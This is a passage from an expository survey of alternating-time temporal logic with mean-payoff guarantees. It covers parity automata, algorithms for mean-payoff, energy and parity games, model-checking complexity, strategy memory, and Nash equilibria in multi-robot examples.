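Second, the algorithm turns the goal into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite-state machine that reads only which propositions are true at each successive state of a play. Its current state and what it reads determine its next state. Each automaton state has a number, called its priority. The automaton accepts a play if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

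For the warehouse goal, GF *left* ∧ GF *right*, three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Priority | After *left* | After *right* | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: waiting for left | 1 | B | A | A |
| B: waiting for right | 1 | B | C | B |
| C: both served | 0 | B | A | A |

If the robots keep serving both lines, the automaton visits C infinitely often, so the lowest recurring priority is 0 and the automaton accepts. If they eventually neglect one line, the automaton stays in A or B from some point on and rejects. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that any formula of linear-time temporal logic (LTL) can be translated into such an automaton. The translation covers every combination of temporal operators that may follow an ability operator, once the inner formulas have been replaced by propositions.

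Third, the algorithm replaces the simultaneous moves with turns. In each round, the coalition picks its joint action before the opponents pick theirs. This doesn't help the opponents, since the coalition's strategy already has to succeed even if they know it in advance. The argument would fail if the coalition could choose its actions at random.

Taking turns adds an extra position to each round, between the two choices. This doesn't affect the average, because the algorithm gives the extra position the same weight as the state where the round began, so every payoff counts twice. But it can affect whether the goal is met. If the robots are at staging and choose the left bay, the extra position still has the propositions of staging, so X *left* would be false at staging even if a left delivery followed. The algorithm therefore advances the automaton only once per round.

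Each position of the resulting game combines a state of the model, a state of the automaton and, halfway through a round, the coalition's choice. The last step is to solve this mean-payoff parity game, in which player 1 stands for the coalition and player 2 for its opponents. Player 1 wins a play if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even and the averages meet their thresholds.

### Solving the games

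In a plain mean-payoff game, which has no priorities, two players take turns moving a token around a finite graph with integer weights, and player 1 tries to make the mean payoff at least q. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed in 1979 that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. One can check that such a strategy wins for player 1 by fixing its moves and confirming that player 2 can reach no cycle with an average weight below q. A similar check works for player 2, so deciding whether player 1 can guarantee at least q is in both NP and coNP.

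Whether a polynomial algorithm existed was a famous open question for decades. In March 2026, Ohlmann wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no known deterministic algorithm took less than exponential time. By early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* included algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games that run in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

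The following month, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) settled the question. The algorithm first solves a game with discounting, where later payoffs count for slightly less. It keeps one strategy for each player and calculates the payoff that each strategy guarantees. Every round of improvement at least halves the largest gap between the two guarantees, and after polynomially many rounds the gap must be zero. If the discount is small enough, the resulting strategies are also optimal for the mean payoff. The number of arithmetic operations depends on the size of the graph but not on the size of the weights.

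Adding priorities makes the problem harder, because player 1 may have to leave a part of the graph with high payoffs again and again to visit a state with a good priority. The recursive algorithm in *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) builds a strategy in which player 1 plays only for the average for i steps, makes the necessary detour, then plays for the average for i + 1 steps, and so on. The detours become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average. This strategy needs infinite memory because player 1 has to count ever longer phases.

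Player 2 never needs memory in these games. Once player 2's strategy is fixed, only player 1 has choices left, and *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for that case. The algorithm looks for a part of the graph in which player 1 can travel between any two positions, the lowest priority is even, and some cycle has a high enough average. A memoryless strategy for player 2 can therefore certify that player 1 loses, so deciding whether player 1 wins is in coNP. The problem is also in NP.

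### Energy games and finite memory

An energy game uses the same kind of graph but adds up the weights instead of averaging them. Player 1 starts with some credit and must never let the balance fall below zero. A budget in RB±ATL works in much the same way, except that the formula fixes the starting amount, while the question in an energy game is whether some finite credit is enough. An energy parity game also requires the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even.

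A mean payoff of at least zero does not prevent unlimited debt. If an agent loses 1 unit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and its payoff is 0 in every other round, its total losses grow without limit but its mean payoff is 0. For finite-memory strategies, however, guaranteeing a mean payoff of at least zero is equivalent to keeping debt bounded. Najib shows that player 1 has a finite-memory strategy for a parity objective and a mean payoff of at least zero exactly when some finite credit lets it win the energy parity game.

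One direction is easy. If a credit of c is enough, the sum of the weights never falls below −c, so the running average after n steps is at least −c/n, which tends to zero.

For the other direction, suppose player 1 follows a winning finite-memory strategy. Pairing each position with each memory value gives the vertices of a finite graph of the plays that remain possible. No cycle that player 2 can reach has a negative total, since player 2 could otherwise repeat it forever and make the mean payoff negative. Any finite path consists of cycles, which lose nothing overall, and a remainder that visits no vertex twice. The losses on the remainder are bounded, so a finite credit covers them.

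To apply this to a threshold a/b, one replaces each weight w with bw − a. In the warehouse, the threshold is 1/3, so each weight w becomes 3w − 1. The table shows how a line's balance changes when the traffic always blocks the aisle.

| Step | Left line: change | Balance | Right line: change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staging | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| recovery | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 |
| left delivery | +11 | 6 | −1 | −6 |
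| staging | −1 | 5 | −1 | −7 |
| recovery | −4 | 1 | −4 | −11 |
| right delivery | −1 | 0 | +11 | 0 |

A credit of 5 for the left line and 11 for the right is therefore enough for the robots to repeat the cycle forever. With a threshold of 1/2, the weights would be 2w − 1 and each line would lose 2 units per cycle, so any credit would eventually run out.

If player 1 can use unlimited memory, this exact correspondence fails, because the increasingly rare detours may use more energy in total than any finite credit can cover. Still, *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (2018) points out that a polynomial algorithm for deciding the winner of either mean-payoff parity games or energy parity games would give one for the other. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) notes that the same holds for one-dimensional mean-payoff games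 and energy games without priorities. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues therefore also gives a polynomial method for one-dimensional energy games.

### The complexity of model checking

Najib's main results depend on how much memory the coalition may use. The last column covers a single ability formula with no temporal goal.

| Coalition's memory | One dimension | Several dimensions | Several dimensions, no goal |
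|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Finite | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | coNP-complete |
| Perfect recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | open | coNP-complete |

Adding a guaranteed average does not raise the complexity class of model checking for ATL\*, which is already 2EXPTIME-complete. The automaton for a goal of length m can have about 2 to the power 2ᵐ states, but only about 2ᵐ priorities. Solving the game takes time roughly equal to the number of positions raised to the power of the number of priorities. Multiplying the exponents 2ᵐ and 2ᵐ gives 2²ᵐ, so the time is about 2 to the power 2²ᵐ, which is still doubly exponential.

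For several dimensions and finite memory, Najib uses an algorithm that Colcombet, Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz published in 2017. The exponent in its running time depends only on the number of dimensions and priorities. This avoids the triply exponential time of the obvious method, which would run the coNP procedure for energy games on a doubly exponential graph.

The memoryless case is easier because an algorithm can guess the coalition's action at each state and then check all the remaining plays. It checks the goal as an ordinary LTL formula, and it checks the averages by looking for cycles whose average payoff violates the required bound.

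Simpler goals also reduce the complexity. Najib considers formulas in which each ability operator has a single temporal operator directly behind it, as in ATL. With one dimension, he shows that deciding such a formula is in NP and coNP if it has no nested abilities, and otherwise takes polynomial time with a subroutine for mean-payoff parity games. The new algorithm for mean-payoff games improves on this, because these formulas do not actually need priorities. If C must reach a state where χ is true and also guarantee an average, it can pursue the two aims one after the other:

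⟨⟨C : Λ⟩⟩F χ is equivalent to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F (χ ∧ ⟨⟨C : Λ⟩⟩⊤)

The coalition first reaches a suitable state from which it can guarantee the average, then works on the average. Any losses on the way do not affect the long-run average. The same reasoning works for X and U. For G *safe*, one deletes the states from which C cannot be sure of staying safe, along with any actions that might lead out of the remaining states, and solves a mean-payoff game on what is left. So with one dimension, model checking for this part of the logic takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL.

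Najib also studies GR(1) goals, which engineers often use to specify controllers. They have the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₖ)

and mean that if every assumption about the environment holds infinitely often, so does every guarantee. The warehouse goal is a case with two guarantees and no assumptions. A general automaton construction is unnecessary here. Two counters are enough, one that waits for each assumption in turn and one that does the same for the guarantees. The priority is 0 when the second counter completes a cycle, 1 when only the first does, and 2 otherwise.

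The automaton therefore has only about mk states and three priorities. With so few priorities, the recursive method for mean-payoff parity games solves only polynomially many plain mean-payoff games. Together with the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, this makes model checking for GR(1) goals polynomial as well, for one dimension and perfect recall.

### Why averages are easier than totals

Both QATL\* and ATL\*mp combine temporal goals with payoffs, but the undecidability proofs for QATL\* rely on testing whether an agent's total is zero. This test is impossible in ATL\*mp because it has no guards and its formulas cannot refer to the current total. Without guards, payoffs never affect which actions are available, and the game graph remains finite. Long-run averages don't determine the total either, since two plays whose totals always differ by exactly a million units have the same average.

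In exchange, ATL\*mp leaves out much of what QATL\* can express. It cannot express goals such as becoming a millionaire or never going into debt. A robot's available actions can depend on its battery charge only if the states themselves record the charge, which requires the charge to have an upper limit.

Games can be undecidable even when their objectives concern only averages. In *Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Games are Undecidable*, Velner (2014) considers games with several dimensions in which the objective can combine upper and lower bounds on averages using "and" and "or". He proves that no algorithm can determine the winner in general when both players have unlimited memory. ATL\*mp avoids this result by allowing only lower bounds joined by "and".

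The choice of the lower limit also matters. According to *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012), games with several lower averages are coNP-complete, whereas games with several upper averages have a polynomial algorithm if ordinary mean-payoff games do, which is now the case. Upper averages are easier because player 1 can work on one dimension at a time, in ever longer phases, and let the others fall in the meantime. In the warehouse, a guarantee on upper averages would mean that each production line had a good record sometimes, but not reliably.

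Najib leaves one case open: several averages with a temporal goal and perfect recall. Algorithms exist for several averages without a goal, and with a goal if the coalition has finite memory. But Najib's finite-memory proof begins by fixing a strategy and examining the cycles of a finite graph, and a strategy with unlimited memory may not produce a finite graph. Results on energy games don't directly settle this case either. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) shows that finite memory is always enough to win an energy parity game, even with several dimensions, while a mean-payoff parity game may require infinite memory.

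Velner's proof does not apply to this case because it relies on combinations that ATL\*mp excludes. A general theorem that Martin proved in 1975 guarantees that one of the two players has a winning strategy in every such game. The theorem gives no method for determining which player does, so it is not even known whether the problem is decidable.

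## How much memory a payoff guarantee needs

What a coalition can guarantee may depend on how much its members remember. In ATL\*, on a finite model with full information, a coalition that can force a goal with perfect recall can also force it with some finite memory. In ATL\*mp, forcing a goal can require infinite memory, even in a game with two states and only one agent.

### Why finite memory is enough for temporal goals

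The model-checking algorithm for ATL\*mp combines the game with a parity automaton for the goal. Without payoffs, the result is an ordinary parity game. *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities* recalls that one of the two players can always win such a game by looking only at the current position. When the coalition has to choose, the position consists of a state of the model and a state of the automaton. The coalition can see the model's state, so it only has to remember the automaton's state.

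For simple goals the memory can be small. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking* (2017) shows that 3ᵏ − 2ᵏ memory values are enough for goals that combine up to k basic objectives, such as F *p* and G *q*, using "and", "or" and "not". This is the number of ways to mark each objective as achieved, failed or undecided, with at least one still undecided. It equals 1 for a single objective (as in ATL), 5 for two and 19 for three.

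No fixed number of memory values is enough for every goal. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, gives a one-player game in which the agent can wait or go, and must go in exactly round k. While it waits, it sees the same state every round. With fewer than k memory values, some value repeats before round k, and from then on the agent repeats its earlier behaviour, so it goes too early or waits forever. Vester also shows that fixing the number of values in advance makes model checking for ATL\* easier. It is then PSPACE-complete, compared with 2EXPTIME-complete for finite memory with no fixed limit.

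Full information is essential here. In another of Vester's games, a third player decides when to signal each of two agents, who cannot see everything that happens. An agent that receives the signal after round v must recite the v-th step of a fixed computation, and the third player can expose any mistake. If the computation never repeats, agents with perfect recall succeed, but agents with finite memory fail, because m memory values allow at most m different recitations. The agents only have to avoid an error forever, which needs no memory when they have full information.

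### A game with two states

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* separates the memory classes with the following game. One agent starts in state s, where the payoff is 0. In state u, the payoff is 1. In each round, the agent can stay where it is or go to the other state. The proposition *p* is true only in s, and the formula

⟨⟨1 : mp₁ ≥ q⟩⟩GF *p*

means that the agent can visit s infinitely often and still have a mean payoff of at least q.

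A memoryless strategy fixes one action for each state, so only three plays are possible:

| Strategy | Play | Mean payoff | s infinitely often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in s | s, s, s, s, … | 0 | yes |
| go to u and stay there | s, u, u, u, … | 1 | no |
| always go | s, u, s, u, … | 1/2 | yes |

The best mean payoff a memoryless strategy can achieve while meeting the goal is therefore 1/2. With two memory values, the agent can tell its first round in u from its second and leave after the second. The play then repeats s, u, u forever, and the mean payoff is 2/3.

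In general, the highest mean payoff the agent can get with m memory values is m/(m + 1). The agent sees the same state every round while it is in u, so if a memory value repeated during a stay, the agent would never leave. Each stay that ends therefore lasts at most m rounds, and each visit to s, which pays nothing, is followed by at most m units. The agent can reach this limit by counting the rounds in u from 1 to m and then returning to s. With nine values it gets 9/10, and with 99 it gets 99/100.

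No finite-memory strategy achieves a mean payoff of 1, but a strategy with perfect recall can. Najib's strategy stays in u for 2 rounds after the first visit to s, 4 after the second, 8 after the third, and so on. The running average dips with each visit to s, so the table also gives the average just after the next visit.

| Stay | Rounds in u | Total rounds so far | Average at the end of the stay | Average after the next visit to s |
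|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 | 0.824 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 32 | 67 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,056 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

After i stays, the agent has spent i of the total i + 2ⁱ⁺¹ − 2 rounds in s. This total grows much faster than i, so the average at the end of each stay tends to 1. The average at the dips also tends to 1, so the lower limit is exactly 1.

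The stays don't have to double. If the i-th stay lasts i rounds, the average after it is 1 − 2/(i + 3), which also tends to 1.

### Thresholds below the best value

In this game, finite memory achieves every threshold below 1 but not 1 itself. Najib proves that, for every game, coalition and temporal goal with a threshold on a single dimension, if the coalition can guarantee the goal and a mean payoff of at least q′ with perfect recall, then it can guarantee the goal and at least q with finite memory, for every q below q′. The best value is therefore the same with finite memory as with perfect recall, and a binary search over thresholds converges to it in both cases. The two can differ only in whether the coalition attains that value exactly.

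A coalition that can average q′ builds up a surplus of about q′ − q per round over the lower threshold q. It can play for the average until the surplus covers what it would lose on a detour to the states its goal requires, make the detour, and then start building the surplus again. The coalition loses a limited amount on each detour, so it never has to count beyond a fixed number.

In *Energy Parity Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2010) construct strategies of this kind for games in which a balance must never fall below zero. They prove that n × d × W memory values are enough, where n is the number of positions, d is the number of priorities and W is the largest weight in absolute value. One of their examples shows why the weights matter. Suppose ten states form a row, each move along it uses 1,000 units, and an agent can gain 1 unit per round at the far end. The agent must return to the start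 infinitely often. Each round trip uses 18,000 units, so the agent has to count 18,000 rounds at the far end before it sets off.

The player needs memory because it has to make the detour again and again. Chatterjee and Doyen show that a player in an energy game needs no memory if it only has to avoid certain states from some point on. In ATL\*mp, a goal such as F *finished* with a threshold in one dimension needs one bit of memory, which records whether the coalition has reached the goal. After that, the coalition can follow a memoryless strategy for the average, even at the best possible threshold.

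Not every recurring goal causes a gap. The warehouse robots had to keep serving both loading bays, and they achieved their best common average of exactly 1/3 with one bit of memory.

With several dimensions, a gap between finite and infinite memory can appear even without a temporal goal. Consider a machine that serves two clients at different sites and earns 1 unit per round for the client whose site it is at. Changing sites takes one round, which earns nothing. If the machine spends nine rounds at each site, each client gets 9 units every 20 rounds, an average of 0.45. Longer stays bring both averages closer to 1/2, but no finite-memory strategy gives both clients 1/2, because it would have to keep losing rounds to site changes at a fixed minimum rate. If the stays grow by one round each time, both long-run averages are exactly 1/2. If the stays double each time, each client is guaranteed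 only 1/3, as with the two robots paid in turn.

Najib extends the approximation theorem to several dimensions when there is no temporal goal, provided the finite-memory thresholds are lower in every dimension. He does not prove it for several dimensions with a temporal goal.

*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that in one-player games with chance, randomising can remove the need for memory when the agent wants to achieve both a positive average payoff and a parity goal with probability 1. But in concurrent games with random choices, even near-optimal strategies may need infinite memory, according to *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024).

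### The price of precision

In the two-state game, the agent needs at least b − 1 memory values to meet a threshold of 1 − 1/b. The savings method replaces each payoff w with bw − (b − 1), so the agent loses b − 1 units in each round in s and earns 1 in each round in u. It must therefore spend b − 1 rounds in u for each round in s, and by the earlier argument, counting them requires at least that many memory values. Najib gives slightly looser bounds for this game, a minimum of b/2 and a maximum of b.

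For a threshold of 1, the same calculation gives a loss of 1 in s and a gain of 0 in u, so the agent can never make up the loss from a visit to s.

Najib also proves that, for any fixed game and goal, if finite memory can achieve a threshold a/b, the number of memory values needed grows at most in proportion to b. In the two-state game, the number needed does grow that fast.

The number of memory values needed grows exponentially with the number of digits in the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 needs 9 memory values, 0.99 needs 99, and 0.999999 needs 999,999. A table of the last strategy would need about a million rows, but a program can implement it with a 20-bit counter.

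### What "can guarantee" means

Under perfect recall, a model checker will confirm that the agent can visit s infinitely often with a mean payoff of 1. However, an engineer could not build a controller that does this, because no machine with a fixed amount of memory can carry out the strategy. If the required mean payoff is lowered to 0.999999, a fixed amount of memory is enough.

The memory would hardly matter in practice. If the stays last 1, 2, 3 rounds and so on, then after a billion rounds the agent is still counting to a number below 45,000, which takes 16 bits. A more serious drawback is that the agent goes longer and longer without visiting s.

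*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) describes a more practical case, an arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it earns 1 unit in every round without a grant because the designers want as few grants as possible. Granting every k rounds gives an average of 1 − 1/k, so every finite machine can be beaten by another finite machine. An arbiter with infinite memory can reach an average of 1 by granting only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A client who asks just after round 1,048,576 then waits more than a million rounds.

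The formula is true, but the arbiter is useless because the specification rewards delay without limiting it. Bloem and colleagues suggest combining the same requirement with a reward for quick grants instead. They also prove that finite machines can get arbitrarily close to the best value in the games they study.

### Opponents with memory

Giving a coalition more memory never takes away an ability, but giving its opponents more memory can. In the lamp game, where matching switches turn the lamp on, agent 1 can force F *lit* from the dark against a memoryless opponent. If agent 1 has perfect recall, it can also do so against an opponent with any finite memory.

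For example, agent 1 can play up in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and down in all other rounds. While the lamp is off, agent 2 sees the same state every round, so with finite memory its choices eventually settle into a loop. To keep the lamp off, it would have to play the exact opposite of agent 1's sequence, which never settles into a loop, so the switches eventually match. If agent 2 has perfect recall, it can play the opposite sequence, and agent 1 can no longer guarantee a match.

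| Agent 1's memory | Agent 2's memory | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *lit* from the dark |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | false |
| perfect recall | finite | true |
| perfect recall | perfect recall | false |

In the first row, agent 2 can run a copy of agent 1's machine and choose the opposite position each time. This is an instance of Najib's general result that, against a coalition with a finite-memory strategy, opponents with perfect recall can do no more than opponents with finite memory. Once the coalition's strategy is fixed, the remaining plays are paths through a finite graph. If any play breaks the goal or misses a threshold, then so does some play that ends in a loop, and the opponents need only finite memory to follow that play.

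Definitions of memoryless ability differ on whether the opponents must also use memoryless strategies. Najib follows the usual convention for ATL and restricts only the coalition. In Strategy Logic, each strategy has its own quantifier, so a restriction to memoryless strategies applies to the opponents too. *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013) compares memoryless Strategy Logic with an extension of ATL that restricts only the coalition, and notes that each can express things the other cannot.

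### Negation

If every ability operator in a formula is under an even number of negations, including zero, then truth with memoryless strategies implies truth with finite memory, which implies truth with perfect recall. Negating such a formula reverses both implications. In the two-state game, let A(q) stand for ⟨⟨1 : mp₁ ≥ q⟩⟩GF *p*.

| Formula at s | Memoryless | Finite memory | Perfect recall |
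|---|---|---|---|
| A(2/3) | false | true | true |
| A(1) | false | false | true |
| ¬A(1) | true | true | false |
| A(2/3) ∧ ¬A(1) | false | true | false |

The last formula becomes true when the agent gets finite memory and false again when it gets perfect recall, so neither implication holds for all formulas. Vester makes the same point about bounded memory. If an agent needs k memory values to do a task, the claim that it cannot do the task is true with k − 1 values and false with k.

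How much memory a designer should assume depends on whether the formula is meant to show that agents can achieve something or that they cannot. To show that intruders cannot obtain a password, the designer should allow them perfect recall, because a proof for memoryless intruders does not cover one who keeps a log. To show that a robot can do its job, the designer should allow it only as much memory as it has.

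## Preferences over outcomes and Nash equilibrium

Under the operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, a coalition C has an ability only if it has a strategy that succeeds against everything the opponents might do. Bulling, Jamroga and Dix argue in *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play* that this is often too cautious, and they propose checking only the plausible plays. Opponents usually have aims of their own, and if they pursue them sensibly, many of the plays that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ takes into account will never happen.

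The usual reply is that a guarantee should not rest on guesses about other agents. A designer may be wrong about what those agents want, or the agents may be faulty, hostile or bad at getting it. This reply seems right for a system that has to keep out intruders, but it is less helpful for a warehouse where several firms' robots share the aisles. Any robot could ram any other, so no robot can guarantee itself a safe trip, and the ability operator gives the same result for a well-designed warehouse as for a dangerous one. Predicting what will happen in a shared warehouse requires knowing what the robots are trying to do.

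### Preferences over plays

A preference relation ranks the plays of a game for one agent. Given any two plays, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the agent prefers a first play to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. Here are four common ways to define such a ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | The agent prefers play π to play ρ if |
|---|---|
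| one temporal goal | π satisfies the goal and ρ does not |
| ordered list of goals | π satisfies a goal that comes before every goal ρ satisfies |
| mean payoff | π has the higher mean payoff |
| goal, then mean payoff | only π satisfies the goal, or the two plays agree on the goal and π has the higher mean payoff |

A single goal divides the plays into just two classes, but the ordered lists that Bulling and colleagues use allow more. A robot with the list F *delivered*, G *safe* most wants to deliver its parcel, even at some risk. If it doesn't deliver, it prefers to stay safe.

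A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each agent. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a play it prefers by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The others' actions may still change, since their strategies may react to what the deviating agent does.

### A property that no player can force

Bulling and colleagues give a variant of matching pennies in which two players each show heads or tails. We assume they play only once. If both show heads, both win a prize. If both show tails, only player 2 wins one, and if the coins differ, neither does. Each player cares only about its own prize, which is worth 1.

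| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let *win2* be true once player 2 has won. Neither ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *win2* nor ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F *win2* is true, because whatever one player shows, the other can show the opposite.

The game has two Nash equilibria. If both players show heads, both get the most they can. If both show tails, player 2 has its prize, and player 1 would still win nothing by switching to heads. They could agree to switch to heads together, but Nash equilibrium considers only changes by one player at a time. When the coins differ, the player showing tails has a reason to switch to heads. So player 2 wins in every equilibrium, although no player can force this.

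The prediction assumes that both players expect the same equilibrium. If player 1 expects the second equilibrium and shows tails, while player 2 expects the first and shows heads, nobody wins.

We can also predict more by making further assumptions about how the players choose. For player 1, heads weakly dominates tails, meaning that it is never worse and is better if player 2 shows heads. If player 1 therefore shows heads and player 2 expects this, player 2 also shows heads and both win.

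### Rational verification

Rational verification is the problem of determining which temporal properties hold when the agents play a Nash equilibrium. Given a game, the agents' preferences and a formula φ, the task is to decide whether φ is true on the play of some equilibrium, or of every equilibrium. An algorithm for either version also solves the other, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in none.

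Knowing that a property holds in every equilibrium is of little use if the game has no equilibrium. In the lamp game, the lamp comes on if the two agents' switches match. Suppose the lamp starts dark, agent 1's goal is F *lit* and agent 2's is G ¬*lit*. If a profile lights the lamp at some point, agent 2 can do better by always setting its switch opposite to agent 1's. If a profile keeps the lamp dark, agent 1 can do better by matching agent 2. The game therefore has no equilibrium, so every property, even a contradictory one, trivially holds in every equilibrium.

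*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), a tool that takes a model of the system, an LTL goal for each agent and an LTL claim. EVE determines whether a Nash equilibrium exists and whether the claim holds in some or all equilibria, and it can construct equilibrium strategies. It does this by solving a collection of parity games.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that the general problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, even if the model lists every state explicitly. Ordinary LTL model checking needs only polynomial space. The paper also shows that for GR(1) specifications, of the form "if these assumptions hold infinitely often, so do these guarantees", several versions of the problem need only polynomial space, and some only polynomial time.

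Some approaches do not treat every agent as a player in equilibrium. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) mentions a setting where the environment has several objectives and produces only Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning it could not do better on one objective without doing worse on another.

### A goal first, then an average

If agents care only about a temporal goal, a robot that delivers its parcels directly is no better off than one that wanders for hours between deliveries. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, 2020) uses the mean payoff to break such ties.

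Their games are concurrent game models in which every state has an integer weight for each agent, and each agent a has an LTL goal γₐ. A play gives agent a a pair (x, y), where x records whether the play satisfies γₐ and y is a's mean payoff. The agent compares pairs as a dictionary orders words:

(x, y) < (x′, y′) if x = missed and x′ = met, or if x = x′ and y < y′

The order is therefore called lexicographic. An agent is better off meeting its goal with an average of −1,000 than missing it with an average of 1,000. This suits strict requirements, such as never crashing, but not aims that an agent would give up for a large enough improvement in the average.

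The equilibrium strategies must have finite memory so that engineers can build them. The resulting play eventually repeats a loop forever, so its running average converges. This also makes it safe to represent costs as negative weights. If the average kept oscillating, the lower limit of the negated costs could differ from the negated lower limit of the costs.

Strategies in these games depend on the history of joint actions, not just the states. Gutierrez and colleagues chose this definition because it guarantees that two models that behave identically step by step have the same equilibria. This is not guaranteed if strategies depend only on states.

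### Two robots and one exit

In the article's example, robots carry items from their loading points to a shared exit. Robot a gets a weight of 1 whenever it is at its own loading point and 0 elsewhere. Its goal is

G ¬*crash*ₐ ∧ G (*load*ₐ → X (¬*load*ₐ U *exit*ₐ))

which means that it never occupies the same position as another robot, and that after each visit to its loading point it reaches the exit before loading again.

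With two robots, the way from each loading point leads through that robot's starting position and a shared junction to the exit. After a few preliminary moves, the robots can repeat this cycle:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | junction | start 2 |
| 2 | start 1 | junction |
| 3 | loading point 1 | exit |
| 4 | start 1 | junction |
| 5 | junction | start 2 |
| 6 | exit | loading point 2 |

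The robots never meet, and each loads once every six steps, for an average of 1/6. The exit is three moves from each loading point, so no robot can do better without missing its goal. The cycle is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

The robots also meet their goals if they stay at their starting positions forever, but their averages are then 0. Gutierrez and colleagues present this as an equilibrium for robots that disregard gains of up to 1/6. A threat can make it an equilibrium even for robots that care about every gain. Suppose robot 2 stays put as long as robot 1 does. If robot 1 moves, robot 2 waits until robot 1 is at its loading point, then drives to the exit and stays there permanently. Robot 2 gets there first because it needs two moves and robot 1 needs three. Robot 1 has now loaded an item and cannot reach the exit without a crash, so it misses its goal. If robot 1 makes the same threat,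 neither robot gains by moving.

Both robots therefore load infinitely often (GF *load*₁ ∧ GF *load*₂) in some equilibria but not in all. A designer who can choose the robots' initial programs can give them the efficient cycle, and neither owner will have a reason to change their own robot's program. But if the owners write the programs, self-interest alone does not ensure that anything gets delivered.

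### Why the equilibrium is approximate

Gutierrez and colleagues work with strict ε Nash equilibria, where ε is a small tolerance. A profile is one if any agent that deviates gets a pair lower than its equilibrium pair with ε added to the average. If ε = 0.01, an agent that meets its goal with an average of 0.5 must not be able to meet it with an average of 0.51 or more by deviating. An agent that misses its goal must not be able to meet it by deviating, since ε applies only to the average. Robots that idle without making threats are therefore in equilibrium only if ε is above 1/6. The article gives exactly 1/6, but a deviation that gains exactly ε already breaks the equilibrium.

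The article also allows ε = 0, which would require every other strategy to leave the agent worse off. If the agents have more than one action, no profile literally satisfies this condition, because an agent can always change its plan for a history that never occurs without changing the play. The definition works for positive ε, and every finite-memory Nash equilibrium then satisfies it.

Gutierrez and colleagues justify strictness partly by stability, because agents have less reason to leave such an equilibrium, and partly because it makes their proof possible. The difficulty is that agents with finite memory may be unable to punish a deviation fully. Suppose agent a earns 1 unit whenever the lamp is on and wants it to stay off from some point on. To punish a, the others, who control the lamp, must keep switching it on so that a misses its goal, but rarely, so that a earns little. If they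 wait longer each time, a's average is 0. With m memory values, they can't wait more than m rounds before switching it on again, so a's average is at least 1/(m + 1).

Suppose that in the planned play agent a misses its goal and gets an average payoff of exactly 0. If the punishers have finite memory, a can always gain a little by deviating, but for any positive ε, enough memory keeps the gain below ε.

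### Finding an equilibrium

The agents can support a play as an equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates from it. Everyone follows the play, and if one agent deviates, the others act together against that agent from then on. The algorithm searches for a play where, given these punishments, no agent can gain by deviating.

The procedure first translates each agent's goal into a parity automaton and runs all the automata alongside the model. It then computes a punishing value for every agent at every state. This value is a pair, consisting of whether the agent meets its goal and its average payoff, and it is the best the agent can secure from that state when all the others play against it. Solving a mean-payoff parity game shows whether the agent can still meet its goal and, if so, what average payoff it can secure. If it can't, a second game gives the best average it can get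 while the others make it miss the goal.

In both games, the method requires the punishers to choose their joint action before the deviating agent chooses its own, because a deviation counts as profitable if it succeeds against their fixed strategies. This order can affect the value when players move at the same time, although Gutierrez and colleagues claim that the value is the same whichever side commits first. Their claim is true when players take turns. In the lamp game, however, agent 1 cannot force GF *lit*, yet agent 2 cannot prevent it.

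The algorithm then tries different limits on what each agent may get by deviating. For each agent a, it picks one of a's punishing values, zₐ, as the limit. It deletes every joint action where a could switch its own action and reach a state in which a's punishing value is above zₐ. In the remaining graph, it looks for a play that gives every agent a pair higher than its limit once ε is added to the average.

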